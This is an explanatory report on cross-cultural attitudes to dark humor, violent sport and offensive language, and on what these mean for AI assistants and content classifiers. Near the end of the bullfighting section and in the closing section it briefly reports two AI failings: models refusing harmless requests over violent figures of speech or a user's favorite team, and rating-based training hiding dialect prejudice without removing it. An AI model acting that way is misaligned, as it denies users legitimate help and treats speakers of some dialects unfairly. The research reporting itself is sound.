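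A developer could not use this curve to set a waiting period, because it is an average and people differ in how close they are to a disaster. Five weeks after a flood, one user may have forgotten it while another is still living in a hotel. An assistant asked for a flood joke seldom has any way to tell which of them is asking, and it may have no information about a flood that happened after its training.

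### What surveys of humor styles can and cannot show

The widest comparison between countries uses the Humor Styles Questionnaire, in which people rate 32 statements about themselves from 1 to 7. Each of four humor styles gets a score from 8 to 56. Affiliative humor amuses others and brings them together, self-enhancing humor keeps up one's own spirits, aggressive humor belittles or teases others, and self-defeating humor makes the speaker the butt of the joke.

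Schermer, Rogoza and colleagues (2019), in *Humor styles across 28 countries*, surveyed 8,361 people. Affiliative humor had the highest average score (42.0) and aggressive humor the lowest (26.4). The paper gives no effect sizes for differences between countries, so those here are calculated from its averages and spreads. Russians scored far higher than Spaniards on aggressive humor (29.7 against 22.3, *d* of about 1.0). Japanese and Americans scored almost the same (28.4 and 27.8, *d* of about 0.07), which few people would guess from their reputations. Across the whole sample, men scored higher than women (*d* = 0.40).

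The questionnaire is least reliable for aggressive humor, the style that may matter most here. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the answers within a scale hang together, averaged only 0.59 for aggressive humor and fell below 0.60 in ten countries. Malaysia scored highest on aggressive humor, but its averages for all four styles lay between 31.3 and 32.4, close to the scale's midpoint of 32. One would expect such averages if people answered without much thought, and Schermer and colleagues also suspect careless answers there.

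Comparisons of Chinese and Canadian students show a more consistent difference. In *A comparison of humor styles, coping humor, and mental health* (2007), Chen and Martin found that 354 Chinese students scored below Canadian norms on all four humor styles, especially aggressive humor. Yue, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *To Be or Not To Be Humorous?*, compared 121 students from each country. Canadians rated humor as more important (8.56 against 7.60 out of 10, *d* = 0.70) and themselves as more humorous (*d* = 0.71). When the students named the most humorous people they could think of, 47% of the Canadians' choices were friends or relatives, compared with 14% of the Chinese students' choices. Most of the Chinese students' other choices were professional entertainers.

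The tolerance measure, which includes the statement "No humor topic is off-limits", is the closest to dark humor. Canadians scored higher on it (*d* = 0.55), but the gap was not statistically significant once Yue and colleagues adjusted for how individualist or collectivist each student was. This only weakly supports the idea that Chinese users would want more subjects ruled out.

None of these surveys can predict how a user will take a particular joke about a funeral. The Humor Styles Questionnaire doesn't mention death or disaster. People also tend to judge themselves against their neighbors, so "I often tease" may describe different amounts of teasing in Moscow and Madrid. A student who claims little humor may just be modest. Schermer and colleagues used 16 new translations that nobody had independently assessed, and *Time to Renovate the Humor Styles Questionnaire?* argues that each translation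 needs its own analysis. The average respondent was 23, so the surveys also leave out most people whose parent or spouse has died.

### A joke about wanting to die

The hardest dark joke for an assistant to handle is one about the user's own death. A user might type, "Three hours of chemistry homework, I want to die." Speakers of many languages use death as ordinary exaggeration. Koreans add *jukgetda*, roughly "I could die", to complaints about hunger or tiredness. French speakers text *mdr*, short for "dead from laughing", and Chinese speakers also say they are "laughing to death". Some English-speaking teenagers write "kms", for "kill myself", over a bad haircut.

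An assistant that took such phrases literally would alarm a Korean speaker who only meant that they were hungry. But a suicidal person might also say "I want to die", so an assistant that learned to discount all such talk could miss a teenager in danger. Age is not much help in telling the two uses apart. Younger people in the 28-country survey reported slightly more self-defeating humor, but the correlation with age was −0.12, so age accounted for less than 2% of the variation.

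A person who jokes may still be distressed. The designers of the Humor Styles Questionnaire describe self-defeating humor partly as a way of hiding negative feelings, and studies that Schermer and colleagues cite link the negative styles (self-defeating and aggressive humor) to loneliness and depressive symptoms. Culture may make little difference to these links. *Does the Relation Between Humor Styles and Subjective Well-Being Vary Across Culture and Age?*, a meta-analysis, found no sign that culture changes the link between humor styles and well-being. However, an earlier meta-analysis had tied aggressive humor to depression only in Eastern samples.

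These links are too weak to judge a single message by. Among the veterans, the correlation between self-defeating humor and life satisfaction was −0.41, which leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained, and low life satisfaction is very different from suicidal intent. Human readers also find single messages hard to judge. For *Detecting suicidality on Twitter* (2015), O'Dea and colleagues had people sort 2,000 posts with suicide-related wording into "strongly concerning", "possibly concerning" and "safe to ignore". The readers agreed 76% of the time, and more than half of the posts ended up as "possibly concerning".

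A change in how someone jokes may be a better sign of distress than any single joke. Mercer and colleagues suggest that paramedics could watch how much dark humor their crewmates use as an early warning of burnout, though they haven't tested the idea. An assistant with no memory of earlier conversations can't compare a user's jokes over time, but it can consider the rest of the current conversation. A joke about dying from something small and specific, such as homework, is probably exaggeration, but talk of a plan, a goodbye or being a burden to others suggests danger, even in a jokey tone.

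### Crisis line or conversation?

When OpenAI updated its *Model Spec* in October 2025, it announced that its models should pay closer attention to *indirect* signs of self-harm or suicide risk. The *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Many style defaults are at the lowest level, so a user can override the one against swearing just by asking the assistant to play a realistic pirate. Rules against conduct that could directly cause physical harm are at the highest level, and neither users nor businesses can override them. When OpenAI adapts the assistant to a country in its own products, it may change only the lowest level, except where local law requires more. OpenAI has since reorganized the document.

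Under this ranking, local taste can change how an assistant jokes without weakening its safety rules. The ranking doesn't settle whether a particular sentence is an indirect sign of risk. A model can only tell whether *jukgetda* is such a sign if it knows how Koreans talk, so even a rule that is the same everywhere takes local knowledge to apply.

If few jokes about wanting to die come from people in real danger, even a fairly accurate assistant will mostly flag people who are exaggerating. Suppose that one in 500 such jokes comes from someone in real danger, and that the assistant correctly flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 jokes, it would flag 18 people in danger and 998 who were only exaggerating. If it gave a crisis-line number each time, about 55 people would get one needlessly for each person who needed it.

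That could still be the right policy. If missing a real signal does 1,000 times as much harm as sending a needless crisis message, the message is worth sending whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.1%. Among the flagged jokes, the chance is 1.8%.

But this calculation treats each message as a separate event. A user who gets a hotline number after every grim remark may stop making such remarks to the assistant or stop reading its replies, and then the assistant can't help when a remark is serious. The same reply could also insult a hospice patient who jokes about coffins, because it treats the humor the patient most wants to keep as an emergency. These risks are a good reason to avoid automatic replies, but not to ignore a doubtful case, because missing a sign of distress can end in a death.

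Asking whether a joke is a sign of distress is usually better than guessing. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed the research in 2014 and found no study in which asking about suicide had significantly increased suicidal thoughts. An assistant could say to the student, "Three hours of chemistry sounds grim. Is it just the homework, or are things bad in general?" If the student says it's just the homework, they can get on with the chemistry. If the same line came after several messages about being a burden to the family, the assistant should drop the light tone, ask directly about suicidal thoughts and give a crisis line that works in the student's country.

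## How do attitudes to violent sport differ across countries and fan groups?

People who joke about death rarely want anyone to die, but boxing fans pay to watch one person try to knock another unconscious, and they cheer when it happens. Countries differ on whether to allow violent sports, and people within each country disagree about whether it is decent to enjoy them.

### What different countries allow

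Norway has objected mainly to the knockout. Its parliament, Stortinget, voted in June 1981 to ban professional boxing, and the ban took effect the following January. A later parliamentary paper described a broader rule requiring official approval for any fight that can end in a knockout, which it defined as a blow to the head that forces a fighter to stop, whatever the sport.

In December 2014, Norway's parliament voted 54 to 48 to lift the country's ban on professional boxing, as Tonight's *Norway ends ban on pro-boxing* (2014) reported. The national sports federation had opposed the change, arguing that health and ethics must come before entertainment, according to News in English's *Boxing ban about to fall*. Promoters still need permission to hold fights, and Godkjenningsnemnda's *Vedtak 12.03.2024* (2024) is a state board's ruling on an application to hold six professional bouts in Oslo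 on one evening.

France moved faster on mixed martial arts (MMA), which combines striking with wrestling and lets fighters hit an opponent on the ground. In February 2020 the sports ministry announced that it would legalize MMA under the French Boxing Federation. The sport's international body, IMMAF, welcomed the decision in *French Sports Ministry Announces Official Decision for MMA* (2020). Autorité nationale des jeux's *Décision n°2024-025* (2024) later opened one promoter's bouts to legal betting. French MMA already had much of the organization of a sport before it became legal, so legalization partly recognized what already existed.

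Colombia's Congress banned bullfighting in May 2024, with full effect in 2027. President Gustavo Petro said he could not "tell the world that killing living and sentient beings for entertainment is culture." Fans appealed, arguing that bullfighting is artistic expression, but in September 2025 the Constitutional Court rejected the appeal and also banned cockfighting, according to Newsday.

In March 2025, Mexico City lawmakers voted 61 to 1 for a compromise that keeps bullfights but bans killing the bull or using sharp objects on it, CBS News reported in *Mexico City bans violent bullfighting in bid to keep the tradition*. Angry fans tried to break through a police barricade. Elsewhere in Mexico, the rules depend on the state. Sustaita (2026) reported in *¿Tauromaquia en la Ley de Bienestar Animal?* that President Claudia Sheinbaum said this was why the federal animal welfare law leaves bullfighting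 out. The state of Hidalgo will consult its residents about bullfighting in June 2027, Rincón (2026) reported in *Congreso de Hidalgo aprueba consulta ciudadana sobre corridas de toros*.

Spain protects bullfighting as cultural heritage under a 2013 law. Congreso de los Diputados' *Proposición de Ley para la derogación de la Ley 18/2013* (2025) records that on October 7, 2025, Congress refused to consider a citizens' bill to repeal that law. AnimaNaturalis' *PSOE aligns with far-Right, leaves 'No Es Mi Cultura' ILP without debate* (2025) counts 169 votes against, 57 in favor and 118 abstentions. In September 2026, 46 deputies backed another repeal bill, which would return control to regions and towns, according to La Zona Veggie's *Registran una proposición de ley que recoge el testigo de la ILP* (2026). This bill looks unlikely to pass, since Europa Press' *PP y Vox pueden chocar por las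 subvenciones al cine* (2026) reported the day after the general election of November 29 that the conservative PP and far-right Vox would agree on protecting bullfighting in a future government.

### Opinion inside each country

Spaniards tend to disapprove of bullfighting, even though it is legal. Fundación BBVA's *La mayoría de los españoles percibe a los animales como seres cercanos* (2025) reports a survey in which 2,033 people rated how acceptable they found various uses of animals, from 0 to 10. Bullfights averaged 1.8, compared with 6.1 for eating animals. Men, religious people and supporters of the PP and Vox rejected bullfights less strongly.

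In an April 2025 poll of 1,819 people for the newspaper *El Mundo*, 78% did not identify with bullfighting, but only 48% would end its legal protection, according to AnimaNaturalis' *The 78% of the Spanish population rejects bullfighting* (2025). AnimaNaturalis, which campaigns against bullfighting, complains that the question didn't explain what repeal would do. Even so, some people who would never attend a bullfight probably don't want to stop others from going. Among Vox voters, 37.6% called themselves fans, as did 31.3% of PP voters. Support for ending the protection was 58.9% among people aged 18 to 29 and 45.1% among those over 65.

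Supporters of bullfighting see the issue as one of liberty. In Comunidad de Madrid's *Díaz Ayuso en la presentación de la Feria de San Isidro 2025* (2025), the region's president equates defending bullfights with defending freedom against censorship and ignorance. Colombian fans have made a similar case by appealing to the rights of cultural minorities, according to ABC News' *Colombia's president signs bill to ban bullfighting in the South American country*. Their argument gets stronger as bullfighting gets less popular, since minority rights are meant to protect small groups with unpopular customs.

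Comparisons between countries give little support to the stereotype that Spain is uniquely fond of bullfights. CAS's *Opiniones de franceses, españoles y portugueses sobre la tauromaquia* (2024) reports on a survey of 7,500 people, paid for by a campaign group. French and Portuguese respondents were more likely than Spaniards to want a ban, and women were more critical than men in all three countries. In Mexico, 72% of respondents opposed bullfighting in a poll described in Noticias Ambientales' *72% of Mexicans oppose bullfighting and see it as animal cruelty*.

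People also distinguish between blood sports. In an Ipsos survey of 800 people, published by Spain's Ministerio de Derechos Sociales, 10% rated the acceptability of bullfights at 8 or more out of 10, but only 1% rated animal fights such as cockfights that highly. Familiarity and prestige probably help explain the gap, since an animal may die in either and suffering alone can't account for it.

### What spectators enjoy

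Cockfighting was prestigious in Bali. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz lived in a Balinese village in 1958, when cockfights were illegal, and police raided one he was watching. In his 1972 essay "Deep Play", he wrote that it was "only apparently cocks" that were fighting, and argued that men were competing for status through their birds.

His best evidence was the betting. In each match, the two owners made a central bet at even money, with contributions from their relatives and allies. Spectators around the ring made smaller bets with one another at uneven odds. The central bets were largest when the owners were near equals of high standing, and these owners matched their birds as evenly as they could. A man was expected to back his own kin group's bird against an outsider's, whatever he thought of its chances. Money made the contest serious, but people were competing mainly for pride,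 and even a famous win did not change anyone's rank for long.

Vincent Crapanzano objected in 1986 that Geertz attributed feelings to "the Balinese" without showing that any particular Balinese person had them. This objection weakens Geertz's claims about what the cockfight meant to spectators more than it weakens his account of the betting pattern. That pattern also suggests that a fan who cheers a knockout may be celebrating the winner's country, gym or neighborhood more than the injury.

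In *Quest for Excitement* (1986), the sociologists Norbert Elias and Eric Dunning argued that life in orderly societies requires constant self-control, and that modern sport lets people feel strong tension with limited danger. It needs enough risk to be exciting, but not so much that it disgusts people. As people became less tolerant of bloodshed, rules changed to reduce the harm while keeping the excitement. English fox hunters, for instance, came to leave the killing to their hounds and take their pleasure from the chase.

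This account fits the history of MMA, which gained rounds, weight classes and a longer list of fouls during the push for acceptance. But it is hard to test because it can explain opposite outcomes. Norway banned boxing and lifted the ban within 33 years, and the account could attribute the ban to people becoming more sensitive and its removal to rules that made boxing safe enough.

In a 1981 study, Jennings Bryant, Paul Comisky and Dolf Zillmann tested more directly whether viewers like the violence by showing American students plays from televised football. The students enjoyed rougher plays more, though the effect was clear only among men. Rough plays may also be faster and matter more to the score, so the study doesn't isolate the pleasure of seeing someone hit.

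Two related experiments changed the commentary instead. In one, when announcers stressed the roughness of fairly ordinary hockey play, viewers found it rougher and more enjoyable than rough play without such commentary. In the other, viewers enjoyed a tennis match more when the commentary described the players as bitter enemies. Tennis players don't hit each other, so hostility and drama must account for some of the appeal. In a 2009 experiment with television dramas, Andrew Weaver and Barbara Wilson found that people preferred versions with the violence cut out. Fiction differs from sport, and American students are a narrow sample, but these results make it doubtful that most fans of violent sport simply like seeing people get hurt.

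### How fans talk and where they stop

Fight fans say that a loser "got murdered" or "got slept", meaning knocked out. Football crowds sing that the referee is blind and the opposing striker is useless. Fighters trade insults before a fight, partly to sell tickets. This trash talk can backfire. In experiments published in 2018, Jeremy Yip, Maurice Schweitzer and Samir Nurmohamed found that people worked harder to beat an opponent who had insulted them.

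Some of the hostility between rival fans is real. When a Duke University basketball player was injured, fans of rival Kentucky who identified more strongly with their own team took more pleasure in it. An assistant can't assume that every harsh remark about a rival is banter.

Fans still have firm limits, and the clearest one in English football concerns disasters. A crush at Hillsborough stadium in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool supporters, and a plane crash in Munich in 1958 killed 23 people, including eight Manchester United players. Some rival fans have sung about both. In March 2023 the managers of the two clubs jointly asked supporters to stop. That June, a court fined a man and banned him from matches for four years for wearing a United shirt with the number 97 and the words "Not Enough" to a cup final.

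A filter that looks for violent words would miss the shirt, which contained none, and flag "we murdered you", which is ordinary talk after a 5–0 win. An assistant asked for chants about Liverpool needs to know what 97 means there, and that a crowd that accepts almost any insult about a team's defending may still object to insults about supporters who died.

Fan groups also disagree about which violence belongs in their sport. North America's National Hockey League usually punishes a fistfight with five minutes in the penalty box, while international rules require ejection. Quebec's main junior league adopted automatic ejection in 2023, so fans in the same city may disagree about fighting as much as fans from different countries. In Thailand, children fight professionally in Muay Thai, which allows punches, kicks, elbows and knees. After a bout killed a 13-year-old boy in 2018, doctors and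 lawmakers pressed to ban fights by children under 12. Many in the sport replied that the prize money supports poor families and that champions have to start young.

### Is boxing wrong if both boxers agree to it?

The philosopher Nicholas Dixon argued in 2001 that boxing should ban blows to the head. People normally have a right to take risks with their own bodies, but Dixon saw this restriction as protecting boxers' freedom, because brain damage can destroy the ability to make choices and many boxers start young, with little money and few alternatives. In 2015 he made a stronger claim about MMA, that trying to hurt an opponent is disrespectful even if the opponent has consented.

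One objection to the earlier argument is that it would also count against mountaineering, which kills people, and against mining and the army, which poverty also pushes people into. Taking away a dangerous job also doesn't provide a safer one. Dixon can answer that punches are often meant to injure, whereas climbing injuries are accidents. Steven Weimer (2017) disputed the claim about disrespect, arguing that fighters who freely agree to a contest can respect each other while trying to win it by force.

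Dixon's argument about brain damage is the more persuasive of the two because it doesn't depend on what fighters think of each other. It supports changing the rules, but it doesn't show that people who enjoy fights are cruel or give an assistant any reason to reproach them.

### How platforms treat sport

Large platforms generally allow combat sports while restricting other violence. When Twitter, now X, rewrote its policy on violent speech in 2023, it allowed exaggeration between friends and talk about video games and sporting events. Under that policy, a fan could write "kill him" during a title fight if the context made the meaning clear.

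YouTube has carried boxing for years but prohibits videos in which people make animals fight. A Balinese family's film of a cockfight would break that rule, but a film of a heavyweight knockout would not. Consent is a reasonable basis for the distinction, since boxers can agree to fight and roosters can't. In 2019, YouTube mistakenly removed videos of fighting robots for animal cruelty, then restored them after their makers complained.

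### When a user cheers a knockout

Suppose a user writes, "WHAT a knockout! He got murdered in the second!" An assistant could share the excitement: "In the second round? What did he catch him with?" It could also say neutrally that the fight ended in round two, or warn that knockouts are brain injuries and can cause lasting harm.

The warning is true, but the user has not asked about safety, almost certainly knows that knockouts are dangerous, and can't do anything about this one. It would also reject the user's view that the evening was a good one. The neutral reply is safer but, as with the exam joke, can come across as disapproval. Sharing the excitement is the best default. Research on spectators can't show how users would react to an assistant, but the commentary experiments suggest how to share the excitement well. If talk of hostility makes viewers see more violence and enjoy it more,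 an assistant should be enthusiastic about the timing and skill of the punch, without adding that the loser "will never be the same". It also should not pretend to have watched.

The answer changes if someone may be seriously hurt. Patrick Day, an American boxer, died in October 2019, four days after a knockout in Chicago. A cheerful reply that suited the night of the fight would have been grotesque after his death, so an assistant that can search the news should check the boxer's condition before celebrating a recent knockout. If the user took the punch in sparring and wants to train tomorrow, the brain injury warning is the most important part of the reply.

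An assistant should be more reserved about bullfighting because the bull never agreed to take part. It can discuss a matador's technique in a fan's vocabulary without calling the kill beautiful, and it can skip the lecture on cruelty, which the fan has heard many times. It should not assume that a user in Spain likes bullfighting, since most Spaniards aren't fans. Models' refusals can vary even with a user's favorite team, and models can mistake violent figures of speech for harmful requests, so an assistant needs to focus on what the user is asking for. It should explain the betting odds in Geertz's account of cockfighting but not help anyone stage a cockfight where the law forbids it.

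## Do people in different countries agree on which words and jokes are offensive?

When researchers show the same posts to people in several countries, people from any two of those countries usually agree on most of the posts. Nationality explains less of the remaining disagreement than one might expect, because people from the same country also disagree. Large platforms leave many decisions about what is offensive to software that has learned from people's judgments, so the results depend on whom the company asked. On a platform that allows harsh sports talk, for example, the software has to recognize "kill him" as sports talk when a boxing fan writes it.

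### How software learns what is offensive

To train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, a company collects example posts and pays several annotators to label each one, often simply as offensive or not. The company usually keeps the label that most of them chose and trains the classifier to predict that label for new posts. The classifier then gets no information about how close the vote was.

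The invented votes below come from three annotators in country A and two in country B.

| Invented post | Country A | Country B | Merged label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat to burn down someone's house | 3 offensive | 2 offensive | Offensive |
| A complaint about a late bus | 3 fine | 2 fine | Fine |
| A slur that only people in country B know | 3 fine | 2 offensive | Fine |
| An affectionate insult common in country B | 3 offensive | 2 fine | Offensive |

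Country A's annotators agree with every merged label, but country B's agree with only half. A classifier that matched the merged labels perfectly would score 100% in the company's tests, yet it would leave country B's slurs online and remove its banter. Hiring more annotators would not help if three in five still came from country A. Keeping the separate votes would at least let the company see where the two countries disagree.

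Merging a panel's ratings into one label by majority vote also adds chance, so panels from two countries can disagree even if the countries don't differ. Suppose 40% of people in both countries find a certain joke offensive. A panel of five will label it offensive about 32% of the time, and two such panels will give it different labels about 43% of the time.

### How much of the disagreement is national?

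Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, checked for this kind of luck. They had 1,061 annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label 1,580 English posts as hate speech or not. Most of the posts came from an existing collection that leans American. They found the other 600 by searching for words that people in the other four countries had named as hateful. Five people in each country labeled each post, and the majority decided that country's label.

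All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. Lee and colleagues then drew random panels of five from the same annotations, ignoring nationality, and those panels agreed only about 81% of the time. Most of the disagreement would therefore have existed without sorting people by country, which lowered agreement by about two percentage points on average and by seven for Singapore and South Africa. Singapore's gap may also be partly due to recruitment, since the researchers recruited all the Singaporeans through a platform they used for nobody else.

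The countries often disagreed about jokes. Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the 692 posts that divided the countries and judged that sarcasm was the most frequent cause of disagreement, followed by personal bias on divisive topics and by swearing. They inferred these causes from the posts without asking the annotators. Some jokes also required local knowledge. A racist joke about Harlem counted as hate speech in four countries but not in South Africa, where annotators may not have known that Harlem is a historically Black neighborhood in New York.

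*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covered much more of the world, with 4,309 people from 21 countries grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. North Americans, for instance, agreed with one another at 0.14 and with people elsewhere at 0.11.

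These figures are very low, partly because the researchers chose many comments that had divided earlier annotators. Even so, they suggest that a person's region predicts little about their reaction to a borderline comment. Moral outlook predicted more in at least one case. When Davani and colleagues sorted people into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values, one group reached 0.18, higher than any region, though another reached only 0.07.

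Comments that mentioned religious or sexual groups divided the regions most. One commenter asked whether growing public support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most raters in the Arab countries, the Indian region, Latin America and North America found this offensive, while most in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese-influenced part of Asia did not. This doesn't match any familiar split between liberal and conservative regions, and it may be partly chance, since a comment could have as few as three raters per region.

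All the raters read English well, so they don't represent everyone in their countries. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese-influenced region. People in China probably didn't understand English internet comments better than Americans did, so some raters may have guessed when they were unsure. Davani and colleagues warn against turning their results into policy. A group that takes offense more often does not necessarily need different moderation rules.

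### Whose judgment do the labels match?

If annotators disagree, a company's choice of annotators affects whom its software will suit. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked 484 volunteers on a research website to judge 300 posts from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset whose original annotators were mostly young, white and British. The dataset's labels had a correlation of 0.70 with the judgments of people who grew up in English-speaking countries. The correlation was 0.39 for people from Latin America, and the same for people from African and Islamic countries.

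Some of that gap is a statistical effect of group size. People from English-speaking countries gave about 13 judgments per post, while Latin Americans gave about one for every five posts. An average of many judgments is less noisy than a single one, so it tends to correlate better with almost any set of labels.

Some results did not fit the Western pattern. Scores from Perspective, Google's widely used tool for rating how toxic a text is, matched the judgments of white volunteers slightly less well than those of any other ethnic group. In a separate task about which everyday actions are acceptable, the language model GPT-4 matched the judgments of people who grew up in countries with a Confucian heritage and people from English-speaking countries equally well (0.74 for both).

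On the posts that Lee and colleagues had collected, GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. The gap remained when they used only posts on which all of a country's annotators agreed (95.3% against 87.1%), so noisy labels can't fully explain it. When the prompt asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", the match with Singaporean labels fell slightly, to 73.3%. Newer models far surpass GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but the country test is still worth repeating on them, because a developer might otherwise assume that telling an assistant where a user lives is enough to adapt its judgment.

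### Friendly words in the wrong dialect

In African American English, "his ass" can simply mean "him". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reported that the toxicity classifier Perspective rated "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" 6%.

Sap and colleagues looked for the source of such errors in two large collections of labeled tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary and found that annotators had labeled tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive more often. They then trained a classifier on each collection. One flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English more typical of white users. The other flagged 26% and 4.5% of the non-abusive tweets, respectively, as abusive.

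The annotators had labeled these tweets inoffensive, so the classifiers had apparently learned to treat the dialect as a sign of offensiveness, rather than only copying the annotators' labels. The true error rates may be even higher, because some of the tweets that annotators labeled offensive were probably harmless.

Sap and colleagues also tested a simple remedy. They asked new annotators whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, and told some of them which dialect the tweet was probably in. Telling them this lowered the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English from 42.5% to 33.1%. Three-quarters of the annotators who gave their race were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that context changes judgments, but speakers of the dialect are better placed to say which judgments are right.

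In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) still found it in most of the tools tested, in both spoken interviews and social media.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) extends the finding from offense to emotion. The emotion classifier SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in general American English and 60% of those in African American English. Profanity influenced the models and annotators from outside the community more than it influenced annotators from within the community. SpanEmo builds on an older kind of language model, so the exact figures may not apply to current assistants. But an assistant that similarly mistook a user's cheerful swearing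 for anger might try to calm down someone who was joking.

### Moderation outside English

All of these experiments used English text. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili in East Africa, Tamil in India and Sri Lanka, and Quechua in the Andes. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the four languages using interviews with moderators, users and company staff, and a survey of 562 frequent social media users. Among Tamil users, 58% said a platform had removed or restricted their posts, compared with 42% for Quechua, 41% for Maghrebi Arabic and 22% for Kiswahili. The survey can't show how many of those removals were mistakes.

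The interviews show more about how mistakes happen. Companies often assume that anyone who speaks a language can judge everything written in it. Tunisian moderators therefore received posts from the Gulf, in a dialect and context they knew less well, and Kenyans handled most of the Kiswahili content, including Tanzania's. One moderator interviewed for CDT's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024) blamed most errors on poor understanding of the language. Another, who worked on TikTok, had to judge about 170 videos a day and spent between 20 seconds and a minute on each, which leaves little time to look up an unfamiliar joke.

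Moderation systems can miss local slurs entirely. Tamil users told Elswah and colleagues that platforms left caste-based harassment online because policies written in the United States did not list caste as a basis for abuse. Quechua moderators worked from rules translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some of the banned terms meant nothing in Quechua, and some abuse stayed up because it had no Spanish equivalent.

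Moderation systems can also hide harmless phrases. Creators in the Maghreb noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"), which people use in prayer and to express joy. A researcher at a social media company told CDT that this can happen when engineers train the model without anyone present who knows the phrase. Both kinds of error in the invented table, missed slurs and removed pleasantries, therefore occur in practice.

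Companies often blame these failures on a shortage of training text. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025), based on interviews with 22 AI experts working on the same four languages, also attributes them to colonial biases and systemic problems. A lack of speakers can't explain the shortage, since Tamil has about 80 million. Researchers in these regions have built datasets and lists of local terms, but Elswah and colleagues found that few companies use them.

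Separate rules for each place solve part of the problem. Meta, X and YouTube mostly apply one policy worldwide, while TikTok adapts some of its rules to regions or countries. Moderators said they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but leave it up if it came from Tunisia. TikTok also let Kenyans post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed Tanzanian videos about it.

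Local rules have two serious drawbacks. Moderators often forgot which rule applied where, and a rule that follows local custom favors the people who already set the custom. A woman in the Gulf who wants to challenge the dress code, for example, may find that the platform enforces it. Platforms can use local knowledge without local censorship, because a reviewer who knows what a word means in Tunis can still apply the same standard as a reviewer in Toronto.

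JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site, assigns moderators to posts from their own country and relies less on automation. Its users seem satisfied, but there are only three million of them, and the site also follows each country's laws and norms. CDT's *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (2024), a study of Kenya and Tanzania, is based on 23 interviews and a survey of 143 users. That is too few people to settle whether this approach would work for a platform with billions of posts.

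### A meme and a slogan that Meta misread

Reviewers can misjudge a post even when they understand every word of it. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, overturned two removals that resulted from this kind of mistake.

In December 2020 a Facebook user in the United States posted a comment with a version of the "two buttons" meme, a cartoon of a character sweating over which of two buttons to press. The user had replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag, and the buttons read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." Facebook removed the comment as hate speech.

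Facebook argued that the cartoon could be read as endorsing the two statements as easily as condemning them. Most Oversight Board members disagreed, because people use this meme to point out contradictions, and here it mocked a government for denying the killings while also justifying them. Each statement is hateful on its own, and the satire comes entirely from pairing them. A reviewer therefore had to know how the meme works as well as what the words mean.

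Facebook's rules made the mistake more likely. The company had an exception for satire but had left it out of its public standards, and Meta's page about the case says that the company doesn't allow hate speech "even in the context of satire". Gizmodo's *Facebook Will Clarify Its ‘Satire Exception’ for Moderating Content* reported that Facebook agreed after the decision to describe the exception in its public standards. The Board also wanted moderators to have access to local teams with cultural knowledge, and enough time to consult them. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (updated in 2025) describes another remedy, letting users explain a post when they appeal. But the problem persisted, and in *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) the Oversight Board again criticized Meta for failing to identify satire and repeated its advice about local teams.

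In the other case, from July 2022, a user posted a cartoon of Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader at the time, in a Facebook group that supported freedom for Iran. The post included the words "marg bar Khamenei", which literally mean "death to Khamenei" but which Iranians often use to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta removed the post. The Oversight Board reversed that decision in *Iran protest slogan* (2023) and recommended that Meta generally allow the slogan during protests in Iran.

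In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader*, Meta replied that it had always known such phrases could be rhetorical but had limited ability to judge a writer's intent. It accepted that the slogan was an integral part of political speech in the protests and unlikely to cause physical harm by itself. Its caution is reasonable, since "death to" followed by a private person's name could be a real threat.

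The slogan was the easier case to fix. Once Meta knew what Iranian protesters meant by it, the company could give reviewers a short instruction to leave it up, though they would also need to know whether protests were under way. A list of phrases can't work for satire, because people keep inventing new memes. Reviewers need time and knowledge to work out each one, and providing both is expensive at the speed platforms demand.

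### From judging posts to writing replies

An AI assistant can inherit many of these problems from the filters on its training text and from the people who rate its replies. It also has to interpret its users' dialects. Researchers have found that language models attached negative stereotypes to speakers of African American English that they didn't express when writing explicitly about African Americans. Training on human ratings seemed to hide this prejudice without removing it.

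The agreement figures apply less well to jokes, because hate speech annotators judge whether a post is abusive, not whether a joke would be welcome. A pun in reply to a question about funeral costs would pass any hate speech filter and still be a terrible answer. Two countries that agree on 79% of hate speech labels could agree much more, or much less, about friendly teasing.

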